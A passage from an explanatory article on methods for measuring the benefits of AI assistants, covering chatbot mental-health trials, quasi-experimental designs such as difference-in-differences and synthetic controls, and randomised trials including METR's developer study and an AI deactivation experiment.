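| 20 trials of generative AI | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.31) |
| 18 trials of AI chatbots | 0.26 (0.17 to 0.34) | 0.19 (0.09 to 0.29) |
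| Cognitive behavioural therapy chatbots (10 studies for depression, 8 for anxiety) | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |
| 11 trials of chatbots for depression | 0.46 (−0.10 to 1.02) | |
| Students, inactive or low-intensity controls (3 and 4 comparisons) | 0.41 (0.27 to 0.56) | 0.44 (0.27 to 0.60) |

These benefits are much smaller than the before-after changes in the previous section. The generative AI estimate for depression is less than a quarter of Ash's 0.93. Ash may work better than the average chatbot, and its users had more severe symptoms than the participants in some of these trials. But we would also expect a gap this wide if much of Ash's figure came from other causes.

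The generative AI result is fragile. A stricter method, which accounts more fully for uncertainty about how much the true effect varies between trials, widened the interval for depression to between −0.04 and 0.46. That range is compatible with no effect, but also with a benefit that many patients would notice. Only 2 of the 20 trials had a low risk of bias, and 14 had a high risk. Yesil calls generative AI an "unproven active ingredient", which is fair because isolating its contribution would require comparing it with simpler chatbots that offer the same advice.

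The variation between trials may matter more than the average. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, the source of the 11-trial estimate, gives a prediction interval, which is the range in which the true effect in a new, similar setting would probably fall. It runs from 1.50 in the chatbot's favour to 0.58 in the control group's. A developer therefore can't use the average of 0.46 to estimate the effect of its own product.

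Part of the variation probably comes from the choice of comparison. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of reviews, lists the control conditions behind the 18-trial estimate, which include five waitlists, four sets of books, two groups in usual care, two groups with no treatment and a virtual reality therapy. An average across these doesn't show how much better a chatbot is than any one of them. The review also describes the benefit for depression as similar to that of face-to-face therapy over four to eight weeks, but similar effect sizes don't show that the benefits are similar if the therapy trials used different control groups.

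*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, which reviewed trials with university students, reported results separately for the two kinds of control. Chatbots had clear advantages over inactive or low-intensity controls, shown in the last row of the table. Against another conversational program, the estimate for depression was 0.17 in the control's favour. That estimate comes from just two comparisons, both involving a chatbot called MYLO, and its confidence interval runs from 0.91 in the control's favour to 0.58 in the chatbot's. The pattern looks like what we would expect if most of the benefit came from having something to talk to, but the interval is wide enough to include an advantage for the chatbot as large as the one over inactive controls.

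The evidence for anxiety is less consistent than for depression. The students' trials found a benefit of 0.44, while *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found almost none, with an interval that excluded anything above 0.15. Therabot's 0.84 is far above both. Its participants had clinical-level symptoms, which left more room for improvement, and its control group was a waitlist.

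### Newer models and longer use

Most of these trials tested models that are now well out of date. The Rosie trial began enrolling in October 2023, and *JAMA Network Open* published it three years later. The ChatMind trial and the UK trial both used GPT-4o, and the Spanish version of Rosie ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. A newer model may give better advice and notice more of what a user leaves unsaid. It may also be better at keeping people talking longer than is good for them, and the old trials can't show which effect is larger.

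The results from the control groups should stay relevant longer than the results from the chatbot groups, because they don't depend on the chatbot. People on a waitlist will still regress to the mean and recover, whichever model the other group uses. Future before-after studies will therefore have much the same problem as past ones, even if the products are far better.

Keeping control groups free of AI is getting harder, however. Suppose an app lowers depression scores by 3 points, and a third of the control group uses another chatbot that works equally well. The measured difference will be only 2 points. That may be the right figure for a buyer whose patients already use ChatGPT, but it understates the app's effect compared with no chatbot.

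Few of the 20 trials of generative AI followed people beyond three months, partly because researchers can't reasonably keep distressed people on a waitlist for a year. A chatbot might teach a user a skill that keeps helping after they stop using the chatbot, or the user might slowly lose touch with friends, and a four-week trial would miss both. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average, so we can learn little from it about people who talk to one for hours.

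Trials of this size also miss rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no such case among Therabot's 106 users, but a product with a million users would harm about 1,000 people. Staff also read Therabot's messages after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate response, so the trial tested a supervised chatbot. A company that releases a similar chatbot without that supervision can't assume it will be as safe or help as much.

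## Estimating benefit when nobody was randomised

Many companies release an assistant to everyone at once and ask whether it helped only after it is too late to randomise the launch. But they often have records of how people were doing beforehand, and sometimes records of people who never got the assistant. Researchers can use these records to estimate how users would have done without the assistant (the counterfactual). Economists call these methods quasi-experimental designs.

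Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, argue that researchers should treat a before-after comparison of a deployed system as a simple example of the methods for estimating benefit without randomisation. Other methods need different data. With no comparison group, researchers can project the earlier trend forward. With one, they can subtract its change from the change among the system's users, and with many, they can combine the groups into a closer match.

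### Projecting the earlier trend

An interrupted time series uses repeated measurements from before and after a launch. Suppose a customer support team resolves 8, 8.5, 9, 9.5 and 10 cases a day in the five months before it gets an assistant, then 10.5, 11 and 11.5 in the three months afterwards. The team was already improving by half a case a month, and continuing that trend gives exactly the results it achieved, so the estimated effect is zero. A before-after study would compare only the averages, 9 and 11, and find a gain of 2 cases a day.

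This method assumes that the old trend would have continued. If the team had been about to level off at 10 cases a day, the assistant added an average of 1 case a day and the estimate omits that gain. A long series helps researchers recognise seasonal patterns and slowdowns, but it can't separate the assistant's effect from that of a new manager who arrived the same week.

The method is also unreliable when people adopt a product because of how they are doing. In Camden, admissions were climbing before enrolment, so projecting that climb forward would have made the programme look even better than the simple before-after comparison did.

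The way researchers date adoption can create a similar problem. If they count a scientist as an AI user from the first paper that shows signs of AI-written text, every user has at least one paper in the month of adoption, so average output jumps that month even if AI does nothing. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) examines this error with simulated data in which AI has no effect. Output spiked for one month and then returned to its earlier level. Comparing the years before language models with a period after the spike avoided the error and correctly gave an effect of about zero. The same comparison still found a positive association in the real data, although that association could partly reflect other changes in how often scientists submit papers.

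A flat series can be hard to interpret too. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, describe an earlier study of 39 developers at one company, whose number of commits did not change over two years as they adopted AI. That is evidence against a large jump in output, but AI could have offset a decline. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also warn that seasonal changes can distort comparisons over time.

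### Subtracting a comparison group's change

Suppose a team goes from 10 to 13 cases a day after getting the assistant, while a team without it goes from 10 to 12 over the same period. A before-after study of the first team would show a gain of 3. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second team's gain, which leaves an estimated gain of (13 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 1 case a day.

The estimate relies on parallel trends, the assumption that the first team would also have gained 2 without the assistant. The teams can start at different levels, but the assumption can fail if the manager gave the assistant to the first team because it had slipped from its usual 11 cases to 10. That team might have recovered the lost case, gained 2 more like the other team, and reached 13 without the assistant.

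Researchers usually check the parallel trends assumption by comparing the groups over several earlier periods. If the two teams' results rose and fell together for a year, the assumption becomes more believable. But the check can't show what would have happened without the launch, and in a small or noisy dataset it can easily miss a difference.

The choice of scale matters when the groups start far apart. If the comparison team had gone from 20 to 24, the assistant would appear to lower the daily count by 1 case (3 − 4). In percentages, it would appear to help, because the first team's count rose by 30% and the comparison team's by 20%.

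*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) used difference-in-differences to study chatbots and pay in Denmark. It surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including software developers, teachers and journalists, in late 2024 and linked their answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them to use the tools earned about 9% more than similar people who didn't use chatbots and weren't encouraged to. Users without encouragement earned about 4% more.

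The records show that these gaps existed before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so a survey from 2024 alone could have made them look like a benefit of AI. After the release, users' earnings did not change detectably relative to non-users', and the main estimates ruled out average effects larger than 2%.

Users' earnings had already been growing slightly faster, so parallel trends did not hold perfectly. Humlum and Vestergaard removed this earlier trend from their main estimates, which again requires assuming that it would have continued.

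Even people who used chatbots daily, or said they saved more than an hour a day, had no detectable gain in earnings. They may still have saved time. Employers may not pay more for faster work, and 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks.

The subtraction also removes any effect that AI has equally on users and non-users. If chatbots had lowered the pay of both groups by the same amount, the estimate would still be zero. Humlum and Vestergaard call this shared effect the "missing intercept" and argue that it is small, partly because the 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20% of all hours and earnings in the economy.

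The 2025 version, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, also reported a null result on earnings. The new version stresses how work is changing. Users moved between occupations more often, and those who moved saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed workers. People often change occupation to earn more, so that gap doesn't measure AI's benefit. The records stop in December 2024, so they don't capture the effects of newer tools.

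### Rollouts that reach people at different times

When a company introduces an assistant gradually, people still waiting for it can serve as the comparison group for those who already have it. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) used such a rollout to study an assistant that suggested replies during text chats. The study covered 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines. Agents needed training before they could use the assistant, and only two people gave the training, so when each agent got access depended partly on logistics.

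Agents resolved about 2.0 chats an hour before they got the assistant and 2.5 after, a raw increase of 25%. After adjusting for the month, the individual agent and the agent's time in the job, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.3 chats, or 15%. Experience explains part of the difference between the two figures. Agents who never got the assistant improved from about 1.8 to 2.5 chats an hour in their first eight to ten months, so a before-after study of new staff would have included a lot of ordinary learning in its estimate of the assistant's effect.

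Managers chose which agents to train, and the agents they chose were already resolving more chats per hour than the rest (2.0 against 1.7). Comparing each agent with their own earlier record accounts for this difference, but the estimate would still be biased if managers had picked agents who were about to improve.

The least skilled fifth of agents gained 36%, while the most skilled had no significant gain. Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. The researchers reduced this risk by averaging each agent's skill ranking over three months. They also checked whether strong and weak agents converged after getting the assistant, and found that output rose at all skill levels. Regression is therefore unlikely to explain the overall gain, though it may have contributed a little to the difference between skill levels.

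Staggered rollouts can also give misleading estimates when the benefit grows over time and early users serve as the comparison for later ones. Suppose an assistant adds 1 case a day in its first month and 2 from then on. One team gets it in January and another in February. From January to February, both teams improve by 1 case a day, so using the January team as the comparison gives the February team an estimated benefit of zero. Newer methods avoid this by comparing people only with those who don't have the tool yet or never get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried several of these methods and got similar results.

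*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba. AI improved agents' interactions with customers but did not improve how well they resolved customers' problems, and it disrupted the work of top performers. The finding on resolving problems fits the earlier study, in which the share of chats that ended in a solution barely changed and the gain came from handling more chats per hour.

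### Italy's ChatGPT ban

A ban or an outage can take an assistant away from people who did not choose to give it up. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned four weeks later. Italian developers did not cause the ban, so its timing was probably unrelated to how their work was going.

Three papers compared public GitHub activity in Italy with activity in other European countries and reached very different results. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported a large but brief fall in output. Its replacement, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), covered more users and found no general fall. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period and found a moderate fall.

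| | Users | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 | Days around the ban | Output fell about 50% for two business days, then recovered |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Four working days before and four after | Less experienced users produced more, experienced users did slightly less routine work |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Output was 6.4% lower during the ban |

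The two later papers have conflicting results for beginners. In the 2024 paper, less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the two business days after the ban, which suggests that ChatGPT had been slowing them down. Bonabi and colleagues found that less experienced developers gained the most output from having access to ChatGPT. Both could be right if beginners manage well without it for a few days and then get stuck, but neither paper tests this.

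The short window ends just before Good Friday and leaves little time for slow effects to appear. The long window allows more time for them, but also for other events in Italy to affect the results. Bonabi and colleagues adjusted for public holidays and found similar trends in Italy, France and Portugal before the ban. However, the ban affected only one country, so something else that happened in Italy that month could have influenced the averages, even though the large number of developers makes them precise.

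Another of their results is a reason for caution. Knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, rose by 9.6% when access returned. Their model compares the weeks after the ban with the weeks before it, when Italians also had ChatGPT, so getting the same tool back doesn't obviously explain a rise above the starting level.

During the ban, developers could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, and GitHub Copilot remained legal, so the estimates may understate the effect of losing all AI help. The estimates are also averages over all developers in Italy, including those who never used ChatGPT. If a quarter of the developers had been using it, a 6.4% average fall would mean a fall of about 26% among those users.

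Even a perfectly enforced ban would measure what people lose when an assistant disappears, which may differ from what they gained by adopting it. A developer who has stopped memorising commands may struggle for a month without ChatGPT, but if it had never existed, they might have worked just as fast as they did with it.

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to study share prices. Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI underperformed less exposed firms by around 9%. This is evidence of what investors expected from AI, and their expectations may have been wrong.

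### Synthetic controls

Sometimes no single comparison group follows the same path as the group with the assistant, but a weighted average of several comparison groups does. This average is called a synthetic control, and its weights are chosen to match the group's results from before it got the assistant.

Suppose team A handles 10 cases a day before it gets an assistant, team B handles 8 and team C handles 13. A blend of 60% B and 40% C also gives 10. After the launch, B handles 9 and C handles 16, so the blend gives 11.8. If A now handles 13, the estimated benefit is 1.2 cases a day. A real analysis would match many months instead of one, because a blend can match a single number by luck.

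The method assumes that a blend of comparison groups that tracked the group given the product before the launch would have kept tracking it if the launch hadn't happened. It works badly when no blend closely matches that group's pre-launch data, or when the comparison groups start using the product too.

In early 2026, Microsoft gave its engineers access to two command-line AI agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues used a synthetic control to estimate that engineers who adopted them merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The increase lasted for all four months of the study, which makes a short burst of enthusiasm a less likely explanation. Most engineers already had AI tools in their code editors, so the estimate covers the effect of adding command-line agents rather than the whole effect of using AI.

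Engineers who had been creating at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who had created none. Matching adopters with non-adopters who had similar past output accounts for this difference, but not for an engineer who tries an agent because a big new project has just started. The project would raise output after adoption without affecting the earlier data.

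Colleagues also influenced whether engineers tried the tool. An engineer's odds of trying it were more than three times as high when over a quarter of their wider group had recently used it. If adopters shared scripts and documentation with non-adopters, the comparison group's output would rise and the estimated benefit would shrink.

### Patients who chose an AI tool

In a matched comparison, researchers pair each user with a non-user who looked similar at the start, or adjust for the differences statistically. They then treat the remaining gap in outcomes as the product's effect. This works only if they measured everything that influenced both the choice to use the product and the outcome.

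*Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (Habicht, Dina and colleagues, 2025) studied 244 patients in group therapy at five services of Britain's National Health Service. Therapists offered everyone Limbic Care, an app that used GPT-4 to guide patients through exercises between sessions. Of the 244, 150 used it, and the other 94 did the exercises on ordinary worksheets. Limbic funded the study, and six of the seven researchers were its employees or paid consultants.

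The recovery rate was 25 percentage points higher among app users, and their dropout rate from therapy was 23 points lower. The two groups had similar depression scores at the start (12.6 and 12.0 on the PHQ-9), similar anxiety scores and similar waiting times. More of the app users were women and more were heterosexual, so the researchers adjusted for both differences and for the starting scores.

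The researchers did not measure motivation. Someone who downloads a homework app after the first session may already be more determined to finish therapy, or find it easier to make time for sessions. Users who completed more exercises also attended more sessions, but motivation would produce that pattern too. By week six, only 19% of users were still using the exercises in the app, although an app can help people early on who then continue without it.

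Target trial emulation can reveal other problems in a comparison like this. Researchers describe the randomised trial they would have liked to run, including who could join, what each group would do and when follow-up would start. They then analyse the existing data according to that plan as closely as they can.

In a randomised trial, follow-up would start when patients joined a group. In the NHS study, patients counted as users only if they stayed long enough to download and use the app. Anyone who left straight after the first session would probably count as a non-user, even if they might have used the app had they stayed.

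Suppose the app does nothing, and 24 of the 244 patients leave before trying it. Of the remaining 220, 150 use the app and 70 don't, and 20% of each group drops out later. The dropout rate among users is then 20% (30 of 150). The 24 early leavers also count as non-users, so the rate among non-users is 40% (38 of 94). A useless app would appear to cut dropout by 20 points, close to the 23 points in the study.

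Patients who left therapy early would also lower the non-users' recovery rate, because the study measured change from each patient's first questionnaire to their last, and they had less time to improve. If the app kept its users in therapy, that would be a real benefit, but we can't tell from the data whether it did.

Researchers could fix the timing by starting the comparison a week after the first session, including only patients still in therapy and classifying them by whether they had used the app by then. The groups would still not be equally motivated. It would be better to compare all 244 patients with similar therapy groups that were never offered the app. In the invented example, 28% of patients would drop out with or without the offer (68 of the 244 who had it), so the comparison would correctly find no effect.

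Habicht and colleagues call for a randomised trial. They also estimate that the tool could be worth £228 per patient, assuming it caused the whole difference in one of the recovery measures.

### Looking for hidden differences

Researchers can't prove that two groups have no hidden differences, but they can look for signs of them by checking a negative-control outcome, which is something the product should not affect. In the NHS study, this could be how reliably patients kept appointments before therapists offered them the app. If patients who later used the app were already more reliable, the groups differed in something other than the app.

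*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks and compared each engineer's weeks of heavy Copilot use with the same person's weeks without it. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in weeks of heavy use, after adjustment for the time they spent coding and browsing.

Shared deadlines probably explain little of the result. They would make the whole team busier in weeks of heavy Copilot use, but an engineer's use predicted only 1% to 2% more pull requests by teammates. Using Copilot in programs such as Word and Outlook, rather than for coding, predicted almost no change in pull requests, which suggests that a general burst of enthusiasm for AI was not the cause.

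Heilman and colleagues also found that engineers reviewed more of their coworkers' code in weeks of heavy Copilot use. They take this as evidence that people weren't just writing code instead of reviewing it. But we would see the same thing if these were good weeks in which people got more of everything done.

Their measure of use also includes the number of suggestions Copilot made. Copilot makes suggestions as people type, so an hour of fluent coding probably produces more of them than an hour spent puzzling over a bug, and high output could therefore cause high measured use. The researchers acknowledge that the central assumption of their design is untestable.

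Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a hidden difference between the groups would have to be to explain a result. For a yes-or-no factor such as motivation, the bias is the difference in how common the factor is in each group, multiplied by its effect on the outcome. Suppose 80% of app users in the NHS study were highly motivated and 40% of the others were, and that 60% of highly motivated patients recover and 30% of the rest do. The bias would be 0.4 × 30 = 12 percentage points, about half of the 25-point difference in recovery.

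With the same recovery rates, motivation could explain all 25 points only if it were 83 percentage points more common among users, which is hard to believe. But people leaving early could also add to the gap. If none of the 24 early leavers in the invented example recovered, the two problems together would produce a gap of about 23 points even if the app did nothing.

Another common measure, the E-value, is the minimum strength a hidden factor would need to explain the whole estimate. For recovery in the NHS study it is roughly 2.7, so the factor would have to make people at least 2.7 times as likely both to use the app and to recover, beyond anything the researchers had adjusted for. A strength of about 1.8 would be enough to make the result statistically compatible with no effect. It seems quite possible that motivation is that strong.

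### Which problems each design removes

| Design | Regression to the mean | Outside events | Expectancy | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted time series | Removes it if the launch date was unrelated to how people were doing | Removes steady trends and regular seasons only | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Difference-in-differences, including staggered rollouts | Removes it if both groups start equally far from their usual levels | Removes events that affect both groups equally | Leaves it | Removes it only if it changes both averages equally |
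| Ban or outage | Mostly removes it, because users don't choose the date | Removes events that affect both places equally | Leaves it | Avoids most of it if records cover everyone |
| Synthetic control | Reduces it by matching a long baseline | Removes events that affect the blend in the same way | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Matching or target trial emulation | Reduces it by matching on several earlier scores | Removes events that affect both groups equally | Leaves it | Leaves it, unless researchers also model who leaves |

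None of these designs separates the assistant's effect from the effect of expecting it to help when the comparison group has no product to believe in. Payroll or GitHub records prevent people from misreporting an outcome, but they still include any real change that the expectation produces, such as a developer taking on more work because they feel more confident.

Outside records can also solve much of the dropout problem. Danish payroll data, for example, still cover people who stop using a chatbot. But only about 22% of the workers invited to the 2024 survey took part, and they may have differed from those who didn't. When the outcome comes from an app's own questionnaire, researchers still need to follow up with people who left or calculate bounds for the missing answers.

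Wilder and Zhou want researchers who evaluate a deployment this way to report at least how outcomes were changing before the launch and how the mix of people changed afterwards. Even in a small team, a change in the mix can shift the average. If two agents resolve 8 cases a day and two resolve 12, the average is 10. If one of the slower agents leaves in the week of the launch, the average rises to 10.7 although nobody has improved.

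Employers usually have records from before the launch, so they can project the earlier trend and check for parallel trends. The developer of a consumer mental health app typically can't do either, because it has no data on users until they sign up, possibly on one of their worst days. Unless it can obtain medical or employment records with users' consent, it can't use most of these designs. Randomising who gets the app, or some part of it, may be easier than finding a good comparison afterwards.

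## Randomised trials with people who already use AI

It is hard to form a control group for a randomised trial because so few people now go without AI. In a 2026 survey of Latin American university students, about 92% said they used generative AI, according to J-PAL's *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning*. The other 8% are probably unusual, so a trial of an AI tutor that recruited only them would reveal little about most students.

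Researchers can instead ask AI users to stop for a while, but some will refuse and others will agree but use it secretly. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTS & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running studies of how much language models help people with tasks. The experts said that control groups could easily get access to AI and that models changed during studies. If a provider updates a model halfway through a trial, the result is the average effect of two different products.

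Participants also know which group they are in. A daily ChatGPT user would spot a sham chatbot within minutes, so expectancy effects are hard to remove. People who have to work without a tool they rely on may resent losing it and try less hard, which would make AI look more useful than it is. If people in the control group secretly use AI, a helpful tool looks less useful than it is.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, tried to measure secret AI use. They paid 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, and randomly gave some of them an assistant built on GPT-4.1. They told everyone not to consult outside sources, saved each draft once a minute and recorded who left the page.

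In the control group, 31% left the page during the task. Many of them may have left for reasons other than using AI, since 19% of the people with the assistant also left. The researchers suspected 13% of the control group of using AI. There was direct evidence against about half of these, such as fragments of a chat, and the rest had left the page and then added a large block of text at once. This method would miss someone who typed out an answer from their phone, and could wrongly flag someone who had written their reply in another window.

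Only 84% of the people given the assistant used it, and some people in the other group secretly used AI, so AI use differed by about 71 percentage points between the groups instead of 100. Access to the assistant still raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among less educated participants and 0.83 among more educated ones. Some secret use makes little difference to the conclusion when gains are this large, but it could hide a small benefit.

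### METR's February 2026 update

In August 2025, METR began a new version of the trial in which AI had slowed experienced developers down. By then many developers used agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and refusal to work without AI became a serious problem. METR (2026) reported in February that its new data were an unreliable guide to the effect of current tools.

The new trial had 57 developers, 10 of them from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. As before, developers listed their own tasks and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. It paid them $50 an hour, down from $150.

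| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero effect. METR thinks the true speed-up could be much larger. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay probably added to the refusals. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

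The developers and tasks missing from these trials are probably the ones that AI helps most, so selection makes the benefit look smaller, whereas dropout often makes a mental health app look better. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI would cut the time by 5% on 80 of them and by 50% on the other 20, for an average saving of 14%. If the developer submits only the 80, even a perfectly randomised trial will find a saving of 5%, which is correct for those tasks but much too low for the developer's work as a whole.

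Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks on which METR had forbidden AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people give up on the slowest tasks, the ones they complete make working without AI look faster than it is. Two other problems could bias the result in either direction: developers who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken, and some developers produced work of different quality with AI.

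Selection biases the estimated benefit downwards only if developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. Developers in the original trial badly misjudged AI's effect, but a reanalysis of the new data suggests that developers' forecasts are somewhat informative. TFD (2026) estimated in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* that AI cut task time by 6% overall, by 12% on tasks that developers had expected to take at least an hour longer without AI, and by 5% on the rest.

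TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains in the data, which raised the overall figure to about 20%. This figure is only a rough guide, because TFD deliberately chose values that favoured large speed-ups and did not calculate margins of error, and the speed-up on the missing tasks could have been larger than on any that developers submitted.

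The change from +19% to −18% doesn't reliably measure how much the tools improved either, because the first figure covers all 16 original developers and the second covers only the 10 who returned, for lower pay and with different tasks. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly based on interviews with them, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

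METR is considering other designs. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more people to take part. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from withholding tasks, but the tasks might not resemble their normal work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none of them. That would give developers less reason to withhold particular tasks, but it would make joining the study even less appealing.

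### Paying people to give up ChatGPT

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, published in November 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

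| Outcome | Difference, 14 days against one day (standard deviations) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.02 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Emotional state | No significant difference | |
| Daily working time | −0.05 | 0.58 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 | 0.02 |

Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for tasks rather than for company. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small exchanges with other people, such as asking a relative for a recipe. In written answers, 8% of the 14-day group said they had turned to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI, while 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives.

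The effect on loneliness is small, at 0.1 standard deviations. The trial detected no effect on working time, but AI may still save time. People may have worked the same hours and got less done, and the trial did not measure their output.

The researchers asked the control group to go one day without AI, instead of none, to reduce demand effects and uneven dropout. Because both groups had to abstain, it was less obvious which group the researchers expected to change. However, the trial therefore measures the effect of 13 extra days without AI, which may slightly understate the effect of all 14.

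Dropout was still uneven. By the final survey, the 14-day group had lost 14% of its members and the one-day group 26%. Pay may be one reason, since people earned $80 for completing 14 days and only $5.71 for completing one. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, dropout could have produced part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after adjusting for dropout, but the adjustment can account only for differences they had recorded.

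To join, people also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Without this condition, many of those assigned to go 14 days without it might have refused. But the condition excluded anyone who would have wanted more money, perhaps because they needed AI for work or confided mainly in it. Such people could be worse off without AI, so the results may not apply to them.

Like Italy's ban on ChatGPT, the trial can't show what would happen if people started using AI. Established users may, for example, already have stopped asking colleagues for help. Two weeks without AI can also feel like a holiday from screens, but giving it up permanently would not.

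The follow-up is further evidence that the effect of taking AI away is not simply the opposite of the effect of giving it to people. If loneliness depended only on current AI use, the gap between the groups should have closed once everybody could use AI again, but the gap remained two weeks later. The 14-day group may have formed new habits. They also said they were using AI less than the one-day group, although the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

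### Encouraging people to use AI

Researchers can avoid taking AI away by encouraging a random half of participants to use it more. Suppose 2,000 students can all use an AI tutor, and a university sends weekly reminders to 1,000 of them, chosen at random. By the exam, 70% of the reminded students and 50% of the others have used the tutor. The reminded students' average mark is 62, and the others' is 61.

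The reminders raised the average by 1 point, but most students ignored them or would have used the tutor anyway. If the reminders affected marks only by getting another 20% of students to use it, those students must account for the whole point:

effect of using the tutor = (62 − 61) / (0.70 − 0.50) = 5 points

The calculation assumes that the reminders made nobody less likely to use the tutor, and that they affected marks only through use of the tutor. The second assumption could easily be wrong. If the reminders also prompted students to revise, and that alone raised the average mark by 0.4 points, dividing by 0.20 would add 2 points to the tutor's apparent effect. The division also magnifies chance variation, so a confidence interval of 0.2 to 1.8 points for the effect of the reminders becomes 1 to 9 points for the effect of the tutor.

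The 5 points apply only to students whose use depended on a reminder. Students who would have used the tutor anyway might gain more than that or less.

Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, tested encouragement to use an AI study assistant and guidance on how to learn with it among econometrics students in Chile. Encouragement before the midterm exam raised reported use but did not improve marks. Guidance, which Gallegos randomised before the final exam, improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations and raised the chance of a passing mark by 12 percentage points.

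Students who ignored this assistant may have used ChatGPT, so the midterm result doesn't show that AI is useless for learning. The final-exam result is good evidence that the guidance helped. But the guidance may have improved students' study habits in other ways, so we can't use the calculation above to estimate the effect of the assistant alone.

A larger trial at a European bank, registered as *Moving Laggards*, was due to run from May to October 2026. The plan was to divide about 10,000 employees into four equal groups that would receive training, emails encouraging AI use, both or neither. The emails suit the calculation better than the training, because training could make people more productive even without increasing their AI use.

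### Company A/B tests

Companies often run their own trials, called A/B tests, by giving a new feature to a random group of users or employees. *Generative AI in Action* describes Alibaba's test of an assistant that drafted replies for customer service agents. For four weeks in early 2024, 2,895 agents had access to it and 3,045 did not.

Agents with access used its suggestions in about 29% of their chats on an average day, and 18% never used them. Access cut the time needed to identify a customer's problem by 8%. Using the same method as in the reminder example, the researchers estimated that going from never using the suggestions to using them in every chat would cut that time by 32%. They found no significant effects among agents who had access but never used the suggestions, which supports the assumption that access mattered only through use.

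The 8% is more useful to a company deciding whether to offer the tool, because it includes the effect of agents ignoring the tool. The 32% is closer to what an agent who starts using it might gain.

Companies can run very large tests like this one, which covered 2.56 million real chats, and they can use automatic records instead of asking people how much they improved. Alibaba also checked whether customers came back with the same problem within three days. The assistant had no detectable effect on how often they did, although it raised average customer ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale.

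The results by agents' earlier ratings need more caution. Access appeared to raise the ratings of the lowest-rated fifth of agents by 0.81 points and lower those of the highest-rated fifth by 0.28. The researchers had ranked agents by their ratings in the four weeks before the test, which also served as the baseline, so regression to the mean would push both groups in the same directions. Comparing each fifth with control agents in the same fifth would remove this effect, so it would help to see how those control agents' ratings changed.

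Alibaba gave the assistant to everyone the day after the test ended, so the comparison can't show whether the benefit lasted. A company could keep a small random group without the feature for longer. Even then, it can usually measure only what happens inside its own product. A company that runs a companion app can measure whether a new feature increases conversation time, but it would have to ask users whether they see less of their friends. Companies also decide which results to publish.

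### Randomising the order of a rollout

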